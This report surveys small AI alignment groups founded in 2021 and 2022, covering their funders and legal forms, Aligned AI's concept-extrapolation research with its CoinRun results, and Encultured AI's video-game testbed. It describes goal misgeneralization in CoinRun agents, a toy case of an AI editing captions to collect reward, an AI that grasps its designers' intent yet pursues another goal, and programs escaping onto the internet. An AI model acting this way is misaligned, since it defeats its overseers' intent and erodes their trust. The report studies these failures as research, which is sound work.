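# Small AI alignment organizations founded in 2021 and 2022: what they proposed, who funded them and what became of them

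## Why did so many small alignment groups start in 2021 and 2022?

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers, its users or people in general intend. For most of the 2010s, a few institutes and some teams inside the large AI laboratories did nearly all the work on it. In 2021 and 2022, a number of small organizations started up to work on alignment or closely related problems. They included a charity with a $15 million pledge, a research group in Prague and two companies that hoped to support themselves with revenue. Many of the founders worried about existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Language models had made that risk seem less remote, and several wealthy donors were looking for projects to fund.

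Paul Christiano, who led alignment work on language models at OpenAI before starting his own research center, describes the goal in *AI alignment* as machines that "faithfully try to do what we want them to do". The word "try" matters because a system that tries to help and fails through incompetence has an ordinary engineering fault, which more ability will probably fix. More ability makes things worse if a capable system is pursuing something else. Christiano also adds, in brackets, "or what we ought to want them to do", which is a much harder standard because people disagree and are sometimes wrong about their own interests.

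### What language models changed

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was more than a hundred times the size of its predecessor and could attempt tasks it had not been trained for, given a description or a few examples. *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (Tech Brew, 2021) said it could write email replies and make up adventure stories. The article also explained that such models absorb harmful biases from the internet text they learn from, and that their complexity makes these biases hard to find and even harder to trace to their origin.

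This is a mild form of the alignment problem. Training rewards the model for predicting text, while the user wants a true or useful answer. The two often coincide, but when an error is common on the web, the most likely continuation repeats it, and a model that produces it has met its training objective. Nobody programmed the error in, so there is no faulty line of code to correct. OpenAI's first remedies, as Tech Brew reported them, were both outside the model: human reviewers and a system for monitoring how customers used it.

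Alignment became more urgent as language models grew. OpenAI researchers had found that a model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as developers add parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), text and computing power. These patterns are known as scaling laws, and Anthropic (2021) listed them among its team's earlier research. They do not predict when a particular ability will appear, but they suggested that a laboratory could get better models by spending more money, without waiting for a new idea, while no comparable curve existed for alignment.

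OpenAI had a partial method for aligning models by early 2022. People rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and further training pushes the first model toward answers that score well. A commenter under Armstrong's *Why I'm co-founding Aligned AI* (2022) observed that this had greatly improved current models, and suggested collecting similar data on how human preferences extend to extreme situations and to much stronger systems. How to extend them that far was still an open question, and much of the small groups' research dealt with it directly or indirectly.

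The larger new organizations of those years were Anthropic, Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Former OpenAI staff led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei announced Anthropic, a company, in May 2021. Redwood Research is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Christiano announced ARC, also a nonprofit, in April 2021.

Anthropic and ARC were both founded by people who had left OpenAI, but they planned different kinds of research. Anthropic wanted its first $124 million for computationally intensive research on large models. In *AMA*, a reader asked why several people had left OpenAI at about the same time. Christiano, who founded ARC, answered only for himself, saying that he wanted to work on conceptual and theoretical questions and that OpenAI was not the best place for that. Theoretical research needs little funding beyond salaries, so a group of three or four could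 do it. A small group could also do field-building, which means bringing people, skills and institutions into a research field.

The founders also did not see one another as rivals. Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician who had long worked on alignment, started the Oxford company Aligned AI in February 2022. A few weeks later, in *We're Aligned AI, AMA*, he said that most of the research at Anthropic, Redwood, ARC and two older institutes would help his company if it succeeded, and that his company's research would help them. He also said that a fast rise in AI capabilities threatened his plans, because a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) might arrive before the work was ready. On that view, it is worth starting another group with a different idea, and starting it soon, even if it will probably fail.

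### Who paid

Five funders come up repeatedly. Open Philanthropy, which has made grants in AI safety since 2015, had the longest record in the field. According to GiveWell (2017), it began as a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and it became independent in 2017. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. In explaining why it funds safety research, Coefficient Giving (2025) argues that the rewards for advancing AI come quickly and go to the leading companies, while the risks are distant, uncertain and fall on other people.

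The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organizes grant rounds for a few rich individuals, chiefly Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its method helps explain why unusual proposals got funded. *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) describes the late 2021 round, in which six recommenders each specified, for every applicant, how much good additional money would do as the grant grew. The funders then specified in the same way how far they would defer to each recommender. SFF designed the process to favor projects that at least one recommender was excited about over projects that all six found acceptable, so one recommender's enthusiasm could be enough.

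The Long-Term Future Fund pooled donations and made small early grants, which volunteers chose. It belonged to EA Funds, the grantmaking arm of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. The fund's *May 2021* (2021) report lists 27 grants since the previous November, averaging about $61,000 each, and forecasts spending of $3 million to $8 million for the year, up from $1.4 million in 2020. The fund closed in 2026, and EA Funds replaced it with a Transformative AI Fund.

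The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with money that came mainly from Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and shut that November when the exchange collapsed. It promised to give at least $100 million within the year, and possibly far more if it found enough good opportunities (FTX Future Fund, *Announcing the Future Fund*, 2022). To find them, it gave 21 part-time grantmakers budgets to spend over about six months, typically between $250,000 and a few million dollars each (FTX Future Fund, *Announcing the Future Fund's regranting program*, 2022).

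The fifth funder was the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit founded in 2019, which pledged $15 million to the Cooperative AI Foundation. It became Polaris Ventures in July 2022, according to the *Polaris Ventures* entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site. It is now called Macroscopic Ventures.

These funding sources were connected. Tallinn led Anthropic's first investment round, and *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* in AI Business lists Moskovitz and the Center for Emerging Risk Research among the other investors. The largest grant on SFF's late-2021 list was from Tallinn to the Long-Term Future Fund.

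It is hard to say how far the money caused these groups to form rather than followed them. FTX's money cannot have prompted three of the seven groups below, because two date from 2021 and Armstrong published his launch post on 17 February 2022, eleven days before the Future Fund announced itself. The other four started in 2022, when funding was easiest to get, and their dates don't show whether the money prompted them.

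EA Funds argues that, in general, the number of people who try to found something depends partly on what the attempt costs them, and that a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot runs. EA Funds was raising money for small first grants when it wrote that, but the argument is still plausible for founders whose alternative was a safe job.

### What form to take

A founder who needs money has to choose early what kind of body will receive it, because the legal form settles who may pay.

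An ordinary company can sell shares. Anthropic raised its first $124 million this way, and Conjecture, a London startup founded in 2022, sold shares to venture capital investors. Investors expect a return, so the company needs something to sell. A benefit corporation, which may make profits but commits itself to a stated public purpose, can also sell shares, and the stated purpose gives its directors some protection when they pass up a profit.

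The EA Forum's *Aligned AI* entry classes Armstrong's company as a benefit corporation, which is a slightly loose label. Many American states have a statute for benefit corporations, but British law has no form of that name. A reader who asked Armstrong whether the company was a UK or a US one was told only that it was "UK based currently".

Large laboratories such as DeepMind and OpenAI could build alignment research into their own systems. Rebecca Gorman, the company's co-founder, said it was a business rather than a charity so that it could get the research to "everybody else" by selling to them. She also hoped to recruit people who would otherwise take well-paid jobs so they could donate the money.

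A charity has no owners and cannot pay out profits, but it can take grants from foundations and, usually, tax-deductible gifts. In 2021 charity status was close to a requirement for funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF org funding application for 2021-H2* (2021) accepted only organizations that had charity status or a host that did. In the United States, that status means recognition by the tax authority under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. A company like Aligned AI could not apply in its own name.

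New groups seldom have charity status, and getting it takes time, so they usually use a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives and manages money on their behalf. The AI Objectives Institute, a San Francisco group, got its $485,000 from Tallinn in late 2021 through the Foresight Institute. Of the seventeen recipients on SFF's published list for the round, thirteen received their money through another charity.

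A university group resembles a sponsored project because the university provides its charitable status, payroll and office space. The group may need an intermediary to receive gifts from abroad, and SFF's form gives "Americans for Oxford" as an example. SFF also warns on the form that grants outside the United States and the United Kingdom may be harder to make, which was more relevant to groups in Prague than to those in Oxford.

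Some philanthropic money could go to companies. The Future Fund offered investments as well as grants, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research invested in Anthropic. But *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* lists grants to for-profit companies and to individuals among those that took the Long-Term Future Fund disproportionate time and carried legal risk for its parent charity. Lightcone Commons, the new grant platform through which the fund is spending much of its remaining balance, drops the requirement for charity status.

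### The seven groups

| Group | Start | Founders | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative AI Foundation | May 2021 | First trustees-to-be: Allan Dafoe, Eric Horvitz, Gillian Hadfield, Dario Amodei, Ruairi Donnelly | London |
| AI Objectives Institute | 2021 | Peter Eckersley | San Francisco |
| Aligned AI | February 2022 | Stuart Armstrong, Rebecca Gorman | Oxford |
| Center for AI Safety | 2022 | Dan Hendrycks, Oliver Zhang | San Francisco |
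| Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group | 2022 | Jan Kulveit | Prague |
| Apart Research | 2022 | Esben Kran | Denmark |
| Encultured AI | 2022 | Andrew Critch, Nick Hay | San Francisco Bay Area |

Unlike the other groups, the Cooperative AI Foundation began with a funder's pledge, when its trustees were only prospective. Its 2021 web page listed Anthropic's chief executive among them.

Four of the seven started in Europe, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood and ARC were all in or near San Francisco. Some people saw the distance as an advantage. One commenter on Armstrong's launch post thought it was already hard to persuade successful people to work on a very difficult problem without also asking them to move to California. Another replied that Oxford was like the Bay Area, including in its house prices.

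Small organizations rarely announce that they have stopped. A website can stay up for years after the last employee has left, and a company can keep its name while it changes its business. This report uses four labels for outcomes. A group is *active* if it still works on its founding aim, *pivoted* if it operates with a different one, and *dissolved* if its own account or an official record shows that it closed. It is *unclear* if no recent evidence shows whether it is still operating. *Unclear* does not imply that a group has closed, since two people can work for a year without publishing anything. Each label is given with the date of the latest evidence for it, because the group's status may have changed since then.

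## What did Aligned AI mean by concept extrapolation, and did it work?

Aligned AI, the Oxford company that Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman started, depended on one technical idea, which Armstrong calls concept extrapolation. Training data never cover every situation an AI system will meet, so the system needs a way to apply what it learned correctly in new situations. The company first called its version value extrapolation, because the concepts that mattered most to the founders were human goals and preferences.

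Armstrong had been a senior researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research center. Gorman told Lev-Ram (2023), in *Meet Rebecca Gorman*, that she was living in San Francisco when she met him at a talk he was giving. He argued that an AI will wrongly infer what people want if it has only their behavior to go on. They did research together and then set up the company. Companies House, the UK company register, lists its incorporation date as 13 December 2021, two months before Armstrong announced the company.

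Armstrong wanted the software industry to be using alignment methods before anyone built an AI with general, human-level abilities. He planned to start by selling "alignment as a service" for more limited systems, since companies already have a use for software that doesn't misbehave in new situations. In Armstrong's March 2022 question session, the founders compared their eventual product to bridge design software, which engineers would want even if no regulation required it, because it helps keep their bridges up. The plan was still vague about the product. When a commenter on the launch post asked whether the company could align a language model with 20 billion parameters, and at what price, Armstrong told them to contact Gorman.

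### Lions, huskies and tanks

A concept relies on features of the world that happened to occur together when someone learned it. Armstrong uses the term model splintering for cases where those features stop occurring together. In a 2022 interview with Daniel Filan, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he gave temperature as an example. The everyday idea that today feels hot has been extended into both the physicist's definition of temperature and the neuroscience of how heat feels, and neither is the only correct extension. Even a car in a new color is a case of model splintering, though the right extrapolation there is obvious.

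*What is Aligned AI / Stuart Armstrong working on?*, a short explainer, describes the company's plan as keeping every interpretation of the training reward that fits the data, then choosing a safe one. The early test case was a classifier that had to tell lions from huskies after training on pictures that always showed lions in the desert and huskies in snow.

Suppose there are 100 training photographs, 50 of lions in sand and 50 of huskies in snow. A rule based on the animal gets all 100 right, but so does a rule based only on the background, which is easier to learn because sand and snow differ in color across most of the picture. Training scores therefore can't show which rule a classifier has learned. Suppose 20 new unlabeled photographs show eight lions in sand, eight huskies in snow, two lions in snow and two huskies in sand. A classifier that learned the background rule gets 16 right,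 and nothing in its output marks the other four as doubtful.

A system that keeps both rules can apply both to the new photographs. The rules agree on 16 and disagree on four, which is evidence that the training data did not settle which rule was correct. The system can then show a person one of the four, say a lion in snow, and ask for the label. The answer rules out the background rule, and the animal rule gets all 20 right.

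If nobody is there to answer, the system can act cautiously. Suppose the classifier decides which animals may go into a pen with children. It can treat an animal as a lion whenever either rule labels it one. This keeps out all four odd cases, including two harmless huskies, whereas the background rule alone would have let in two lions.

Real classifiers make this kind of mistake. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites one that confused wolves with huskies because of snow in the background, and another that rated skin lesions as malignant when there was a ruler in the photograph.

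The hard part is finding the other rule, since the classifier's existing rule already fits every label. Armstrong explained this to Filan using pictures of a handwritten 0 above another 0, or a 1 above another 1. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. A program could use hundreds, because any single curve of either zero is enough to give the right label. New, unlabeled pictures narrow the choice by showing which features vary separately. These are the top and bottom digits if the pictures show a 0 above a 1, or the left and right halves if they show digits whose halves don't match. Armstrong said he learned this from building image classifiers, after years of mostly theoretical work.

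Aligned AI keeps its algorithm, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), proprietary. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) discuss it alongside published methods that work on a similar principle. One of these, DivDis, trains a network with several outputs. Every output must fit the labels, and a penalty applies in proportion to the outputs' mutual information on the unlabeled data, meaning how many bits one output gives about another. On the 20 new photographs above, two outputs that both follow the background have a mutual information of one bit. If one follows the background and the other the animal, they agree on only 16 of the 20, and their mutual information falls to about 0.28 bits. The penalty is therefore smaller for the pair that includes the animal.

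In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman tested the company's technology on a recreation of an old programmers' story, in which a Pentagon tank detector had really learned to recognize the weather. The story is apocryphal, so they built the faulty detector themselves by training an image classifier on tanks in bright light and empty forests in gloom. It sorted the training pictures perfectly but did badly on a less biased set. The algorithm then produced a second hypothesis about how to tell the pictures apart, and a person could see which hypothesis was right from the two pictures on which they disagreed most. The post shows sample pictures but gives no accuracy figures. A reader who asked for technical details was told they would be in a forthcoming paper.

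When several candidate goals remain and no person can choose between them, Armstrong suggests combining them conservatively, for instance by adding up their logarithms. A system that has learned from videos of happy people might aim for happy people or for more videos. Suppose it has 100 units of effort, and each unit produces one unit of success at either goal. Putting everything into videos leaves zero for happy people, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. An even split scores best, so the system produces many pointless videos but also happy people.

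Filan objected that the cautious rule fails when two candidate readings of a person's wishes are opposites. One might be that the person wants a high bank balance, and the other that they want a high balance until some date and a low one afterward. After that date, no outcome satisfies both. Armstrong agreed that the rule was a placeholder. He would throw out candidates that flip for no reason, because a real preference of that kind should show in what the person says and does. That is sensible, but it means the rule works only after someone or something has judged which candidates are reasonable.

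### Why Armstrong thought this was most of alignment

Armstrong claimed that solving value extrapolation is necessary for alignment and almost sufficient. He argued that it is necessary because people learned words like "harm" and "flourishing" in the world they know, and a powerful AI would change that world. The AI's own model of the world would also change as it became more capable. If its goals kept their old definitions through these changes, they would no longer mean what people intended.

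He illustrated this with a toy case. An AI gets its reward from pictures of smiling people captioned "happy" and frowning people captioned "sad". Later it becomes able to edit the captions, and produces frowning faces captioned "happy". The expression and the caption had always matched, so the reward did not distinguish between them.

The "almost sufficient" half of the claim is that other alignment methods fail mainly because nobody can define their key terms well enough. For example, the proposal to build AIs that have little impact on the world requires a definition of impact that holds up in strange circumstances. If AIs could extrapolate concepts well, people might be able to convey these terms through examples. Armstrong conceded to Filan that for a set of videos of happy people, the goal that fits best will always be "make more videos of happy people". But he thought that real human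 happiness would be a strong second, far ahead of stock prices or the movements of Jupiter's moons. He called this a strong belief that he had not proven.

The word "almost" matters because a system might work out what people would want and still pursue something else. In the company's post on its game experiment, *Alignment can improve generalisation*, Armstrong named inner alignment (whether a trained system adopts the goal its designers set) as the one possible exception to his account, although he doubted that it was a separate problem.

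Armstrong also didn't think any theory guaranteed success. People have fragments of values from many situations, and these often conflict, so in his view there is no single true set for an algorithm to find. He took encouragement from history, arguing that the sentence "all men are created equal" led fairly directly to votes for women, although its writers had not intended that. A commenter on the launch post was unconvinced by appeals to human skill at extending values, because people do this among others of similar power who can punish them for going wrong, and an AI might not. Armstrong replied that he put little weight on the intuition, except as something to investigate.

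Armstrong had a mathematical account of model splintering, which describes a world model as a set of features with a probability distribution over their values. For example, an older model of a gas might use pressure, volume and temperature, related by the ideal gas law, while a newer one describes bouncing atoms. The newer description can be translated into the older one and their probabilities compared. If they match, the newer model only refines the older one, but if they differ, it has revealed errors in the older model, whose concepts then need extending with care. Armstrong told Filan he was unsure this was useful except as a thinking tool, partly because it was so general that he could easily construct cases where extrapolation works and cases where it fails.

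Some readers thought the proposal repeated coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), an older idea from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Under CEV, an AI would act on what people would want if they were smarter, knew more and had more self-control. Armstrong answered that CEV extrapolates the person and then derives the values from the idealized person that results. He distrusted that process because it could drift toward a bad end point. Value extrapolation carries concepts from one model of the world to another and can begin without psychology. He added that CEV would also need a way to connect symbols to the things they stand for, which he thought value extrapolation partly supplied.

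The two proposals use different mechanisms, but both have to settle what people would endorse in circumstances nobody has faced. One reader asked whose way of extrapolating Aligned AI would use, given how much people vary. The reply was that the company would first look for a solution acceptable to one person and generalize from there.

### The doubts in the launch thread

The most direct challenge to the launch post came from a commenter who knew Armstrong's years of work on these questions. The commenter asked what had changed to make him think the problem solvable, and had downvoted the post for not explaining this. Armstrong replied that the problem was central to alignment, so partial progress would keep its value even if later steps failed, and that his group had managed to generate some of the key concepts. Neither reason describes a method, and the tank demonstration would not have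 settled the question either, because its technical details were missing.

Another commenter asked how anyone would know the problem had been solved. Armstrong first said it would take knowledge of the algorithm's inner workings and theorems about them, because watching its behavior would not be enough. When pressed for specifics, he compared the question to asking NASA in 1968 how it knew it could land on the moon. NASA could point to the related problems it had solved and to a plan that engineers had tried to find flaws in. He said the equivalent evidence would include success wherever full testing is possible, strong theoretical arguments about extreme situations, and failed attempts by adversaries to break the method.

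The commenter replied that everyone in the field already wanted most of what was on the list, and that the theoretical items would be new but looked about as hard as understanding how machine learning generalizes at all. Armstrong agreed that the list wasn't very novel. I think the exchange went against him, although it didn't refute the research. It left the company without a test that its investors or critics could use to see whether it was progressing toward its larger goal.

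In the March question session, a reader also objected that an AI trained only on rooms with chessboards would, once let out, meet far more data and concepts than people could review, and that a small mistake about what people value could be disastrous. Armstrong answered that an AI built to recognize that values are fragile would behave much more cautiously. The reader asked how long such an AI should wait before acting, since there could always be some value it had missed. This is a real drawback of the approach, because a system that hesitated over everything new would be safe but nearly useless.

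### The CoinRun experiment

The company's best evidence comes from CoinRun, a video game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues built to test how well AI agents cope with levels they haven't seen (*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). These agents are programs that learn by trial and error to collect reward. The agent starts at the far left of a level, and a coin, the only source of reward, lies at the far right, with obstacles between them. A level ends when the agent dies, gets the coin or has taken 1,000 steps.

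In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on the game with the coin in its usual place, then moved the coin. The agents kept running to the right and mostly ignored it. This is goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training.

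Armstrong and colleagues define misgeneralization with two reward functions. R gives a reward of 1 when the agent first touches the coin, and R′ gives a reward of 1 when it first reaches the right-hand end. On the training levels, both rewards come at the same moment, so the best way to play is the same for R and R′. When the coin is placed at random, the best ways to play differ. An agent has misgeneralized if its play on those levels matches the best play for R′ and not for R.

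Agents learn R′ because it is simpler and loses them no reward in training. They may not even register the coin. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) studied CoinRun agents that could ask a supervisor for help, and their results suggested that the agent's internal state did not represent the coin.

In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues reproduced the original failure and found a simple fix. Agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level later found coins anywhere. But this fix requires designers to know which feature to vary and to give reward in the varied levels. Aligned AI wanted a method for cases where the new levels come without any reward.

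Armstrong and colleagues trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, with the coin always at the right. The ACE agent began with the same kind of training. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without reward, and recorded the first 50 steps in each. The algorithm compared these recordings with the rewarded and unrewarded moments from training and produced two candidate reward functions that corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin.

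The researchers then made two versions of the agent. A "prudent" version maximized the average of the two candidate rewards. For the other, a person looked at two pictures, one typical of a high score under each candidate, and chose the right one, which provided one bit of information. That agent then trained for 100,000 more steps on the new levels, using the chosen candidate as its reward. The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 fresh levels and compared them with a baseline that always moved right and jumped at random.

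| Agent | Levels where it got the coin | Points above the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (always goes right) | 55.50% | 0 |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE agent with one bit of human feedback | 71.70% | 16.20 |

The baseline is so high because an agent that only runs right often bumps into the coin on the way. The high baseline also explains the company's claim of a more than fourfold improvement, which compares 16.20 with 3.63, although the raw success rate rose by about a fifth. Watching the agents play supported the researchers' reading of the numbers. On one level, both agents jumped over the coin, but the ACE agent turned back for it while the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

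I think this is a real but small result. According to the paper's abstract, ACE uses no new reward information in the new environment, but the best score needed a person to choose the reward. The prudent agent's 65.42% is the fairer figure for that claim. ACE also got to explore and train on the altered levels, while the standard agent did not, so part of the gain could come from extra practice. The paper has no score for an agent trained with the true reward on the altered levels, so it is hard to tell how much of the remaining 28% failure rate comes from the wrong goal and how much from clumsy play. Readers also can't compare the scores with those in the original misgeneralization paper, because the two teams used different baselines.

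Aligned AI's press release, *AI Alignment Lab Achieves Major Milestone in Step Towards Agentic AI*, went much further, where Gorman connected the result to cars that could drive from San Francisco to Phoenix on unfamiliar streets. Kahn (2023), in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it's achieved a major breakthrough*, was more careful and called the result an achievement "if it holds up in real-world testing". Armstrong told Kahn that the agent made good progress even with half of the 50 examples, and that the aim was for a system to find the right objective the first time it met something new.

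No outside replication of the ACE result is known as of October 2026. The paper does not describe the step that produces the two candidates in enough detail for another group to repeat it. Armstrong had written that the algorithm and demonstrations would soon be available for testing. Other researchers have kept working on the problem with other methods. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) presents a training method that doesn't require knowing the wrong goal in advance, but assumes a reliable reward on levels where the two goals require different behavior. ACE was meant to work without such a reward, which was a worthwhile problem to take on.

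A commenter on *Alignment can improve generalisation* doubted that the problem would persist in dangerous systems. The commenter argued that an AI able to do science must be able to notice when two hypotheses fit its data and run an experiment to separate them. It would do the same with its own goal, either by trying both possibilities or by asking a person. An AI unable to do this could not improve itself and would be less dangerous. The argument is weak because it assumes that a capable system would want to settle the question in people's favor, when it could understand that its designers meant the coin and still head for the wall.

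### Products, money and people

Commenters on the launch post had advised the company to sell alignment together with more familiar services, such as checks for bias, and its products moved in that direction. faAIr measures and ranks gender bias in large AI models, and EquitAI constrains language models to produce gender-neutral text. Aligned AI reported that the two won a CogX prize in September 2023. The company had also released an open-source tool for screening prompts sent to chatbots.

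Gorman told Lev-Ram in August 2023 that the company had more sales inquiries than it could handle, but neither that article nor the press release names a paying customer. The documented funding is small. Kahn reported that angel investors put in $730,000 at a valuation of $24 million, which bought them about 3% of the company. In EnSpire Oxford's undated interview *Rebecca Gorman, co-founder of Aligned AI*, Gorman said that the money had come from the founders' own resources and angel investors, and that no grants or competitions in the field had helped.

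The team also seems to have stayed small. In March 2022 the company was recruiting a principal machine-learning engineer and other senior staff, and Oliver Daniels-Koch was helping to answer questions publicly. The later CoinRun paper lists him at Charles River Analytics, and only two of its five authors, Armstrong and Gorman, at Aligned AI. EnSpire Oxford's interview also mentions Sophia Metz, a founder and business student, as a team member.

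### The company and its founders in 2025 and 2026

The latest available Companies House entry, from spring 2024, lists Aligned AI Limited as an active software company. Its social media account was still running in November 2025. By then, Aligned AI (2025) was promoting "AI chaperones", a system that uses a language model to detect and prevent parasocial relationships (one-sided emotional attachments) between people and chatbots. It was also promoting a podcast in which Gorman, still chief executive, explained the technology industry to a general audience. Both are some distance from teaching machines to extrapolate human values, which suggests the company had pivoted by November 2025. Its state in October 2026 is unclear.

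Armstrong has gone back to the original problem, which he now calls value generalization. His post *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (Armstrong, 2026), dated 31 August 2026, proposes either a research program or a commercial entity to do the work. He says he needs investment or grants, a small research team and a modest amount of computing power. The proposal suggests that Aligned AI is no longer doing this research on any significant scale.

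*Value generalisation 2* makes his argument more specific by dividing the human skill into stages. People notice that a situation is unfamiliar, pick out the concepts that matter in it, and then weigh those concepts to reach a verdict. He thinks language models are good at the weighing and poor at the earlier stages. To show this, he told a recent Claude model a disguised version of the story in which Diogenes holds up a plucked chicken to mock the definition of man as a featherless biped. He described the chicken only as a small, pale and rather stupid fellow whom someone was holding by the neck. The model recognized the allusion but argued that the fellow was human. This is a single, deliberately misleading prompt, so it illustrates his point but is weak evidence for it.

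Armstrong is also more open about the danger than the company was in its publicity. Its 2023 press release said that safety and capability are not trade-offs, but he now argues that research on generalizing values will probably make AI better at generalizing everything else, and so more powerful. He still wants to do the research early, while systems are weaker and easier to control. When a reader asked what it would look like in practice, he declined to share all the details, much as the company had with ACE.

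## What was Encultured AI's video game meant to test, and what did the company do instead?

Encultured AI, a company in the San Francisco Bay Area, planned to build a video game with human players. Its founders, Andrew Critch and Nick Hay, announced the plan in August 2022. The game would serve as a testbed, a controlled environment where researchers could try out AI systems and measure how they behave in new situations.

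Critch is a mathematician who traded stocks in New York and worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the older alignment institutes, before joining the University of California, Berkeley. He also designed the Survival and Flourishing Fund's process for choosing grants. The Org's directory profile *Andrew Critch* dates the start of his job at Encultured to December 2021, though he did not go full-time until spring 2022. LessWrong's *Encultured AI (org)* page describes the company as a for-profit public benefit corporation.

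### Many developers at once

Critch gave the fullest account of his motives two years later, in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024). Around 2016, he had concluded that alignment researchers would neglect multipolar risks, which arise when many developers and many AI systems act at once, even more than the risk of one system escaping control. Multipolar risks are harder to turn into research problems, because a single laboratory can test whether its own model obeys but not what happens when many firms each hand a little more of their business to obedient models. Critch first worked on open-source game theory, which studies how programs should deal with one another when each can read the other's code, and then turned to video game worlds that include caretaking relationships.

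Critch and Hay began their August 2022 posts with a survey of safety research. AI researchers who think about human extinction were already interested in making systems truthful, teaching them what people want, understanding their inner workings, and keeping them reliable in unfamiliar conditions. The founders thought the world would be better if at least a fifth of all AI researchers moved to these topics. Two more topics interested some AI researchers and some people worried about extinction, but few people belonged to both groups. One was cooperative AI, which aims at systems that work well with people without colluding against them. The other was shared control, in which people with opposed values, such as those of rival states, steer a single system together.

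They wanted new benchmarks, standard tasks whose scores let researchers compare systems, and they thought two areas had received almost no attention in relation to extinction risk. One was "life-aligned helpers", AI systems that look after living things. Such a system has to deal with soft bodies that it could injure, and with health at several levels at once, since a treatment can help an organ and harm the patient. Living things are also full of imperfections. A person is not the best solution to any simple problem, so an AI cannot work out how to look after someone by identifying that problem.

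The idea Critch and Hay developed furthest was respect for boundaries, such as a cell's membrane, a person's skin or home, a state's border, or the topics that are off limits in a conversation. Researchers often try to limit the damage an AI does by having it minimize side effects, and Critch and Hay thought many of these attempts were attempts to make it respect boundaries. A cleaning robot that must minimize side effects has to consider the effect of moving each object, while one that respects boundaries can rearrange whatever is on the floor but must leave the desk drawer shut.

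The founders argued that such principles might be simple enough to carry over between species. They cited the biologist Michael Levin, whose research shows that opening or closing the channels between neighboring cells can make healthy cells form tumors, and can make genetically cancerous cells behave normally again, without changing their genes. They also mentioned people who had learned to live among lions or handle bees, as illustrations rather than strong evidence. Extending the cell research to a rule that software could follow still relies on analogy.

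They made a similar argument about values. The late neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp had traced many emotions to brain structures that mammals share, and Hay and Gopal Sarma had argued in a 2016 paper that alignment research should use this work. If genes can encode the basis of nurturing, playfulness, fear, anger and distress at separation, that part of human values must be fairly compact, and a machine might learn it more easily than the whole of human morality. A compact core would leave out much of what people disagree about, such as taxes or free speech.

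Culture, the other area the founders considered neglected, covers some of that remainder. People learn languages, customs and many of their values from those around them, whereas cats everywhere use roughly the same body language. Critch and Hay wanted to test AI systems in simulations of simplified human-like cultures, and to watch for systems that change a culture just by taking part in it. To test all this, they started building a physics engine, the software that calculates how objects in a virtual world move and collide.

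### Choosing a service

Many of these tests need people, because whether an AI can align its values with another agent is a more interesting question when that agent is human. The founders first thought of paying people to use the platform, then decided to offer something people would want anyway. They compared six kinds of service on four questions, including whether growth would be safe, meaning that the company could follow market demand without drifting from its purpose.

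| Service | Useful data from people? | Tests of physical help? | Safe growth? | Stabilizing between states? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | Yes | In simulation | Yes | Potentially |
| Healthcare | Hard to get | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agriculture | Weak | Yes | Possibly | Yes |
| Social media | Yes | No | Possibly | Little |
| Therapy | Hard to get | No | Possibly | Unclear |
| Education | Yes | No | Harder | Little |

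Education did badly partly because the parents and governments who pay for it are mostly not its users, and partly because one state might see a rival's teaching software as a propaganda tool. Agriculture would bring in too few users. Healthcare came close to winning. Products such as prosthetics would have put the company in direct contact with people's bodies and well-being, and powerful states do not fear one another's progress in medicine. Healthcare did at least as well as games on every question except data, where it did badly because privacy law makes medical information hard to get, and the company chose games for that reason.

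In the announcement that followed, Critch and Hay made modest claims for the game, writing that saving the world on their own would take more power than they wanted to have. They promised to keep the game open to experiments, reward cooperation over conflict, and ensure that nothing inside it could consciously suffer. They also promised to guard against self-improving programs that might form in the game and escape onto the internet, although they thought this extremely unlikely with the AI of 2022.

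### A dam in the valley

In the test, an experimental AI would join a game world in which many people were enjoying themselves in different ways. If it ruined their fun, by wrecking what they had built or by changing the game's culture in ways they disliked, it probably should not act on its own in the real world either. If the game succeeded, the company hoped to challenge leading laboratories to have their AI "play this game in a way that humans end up endorsing".

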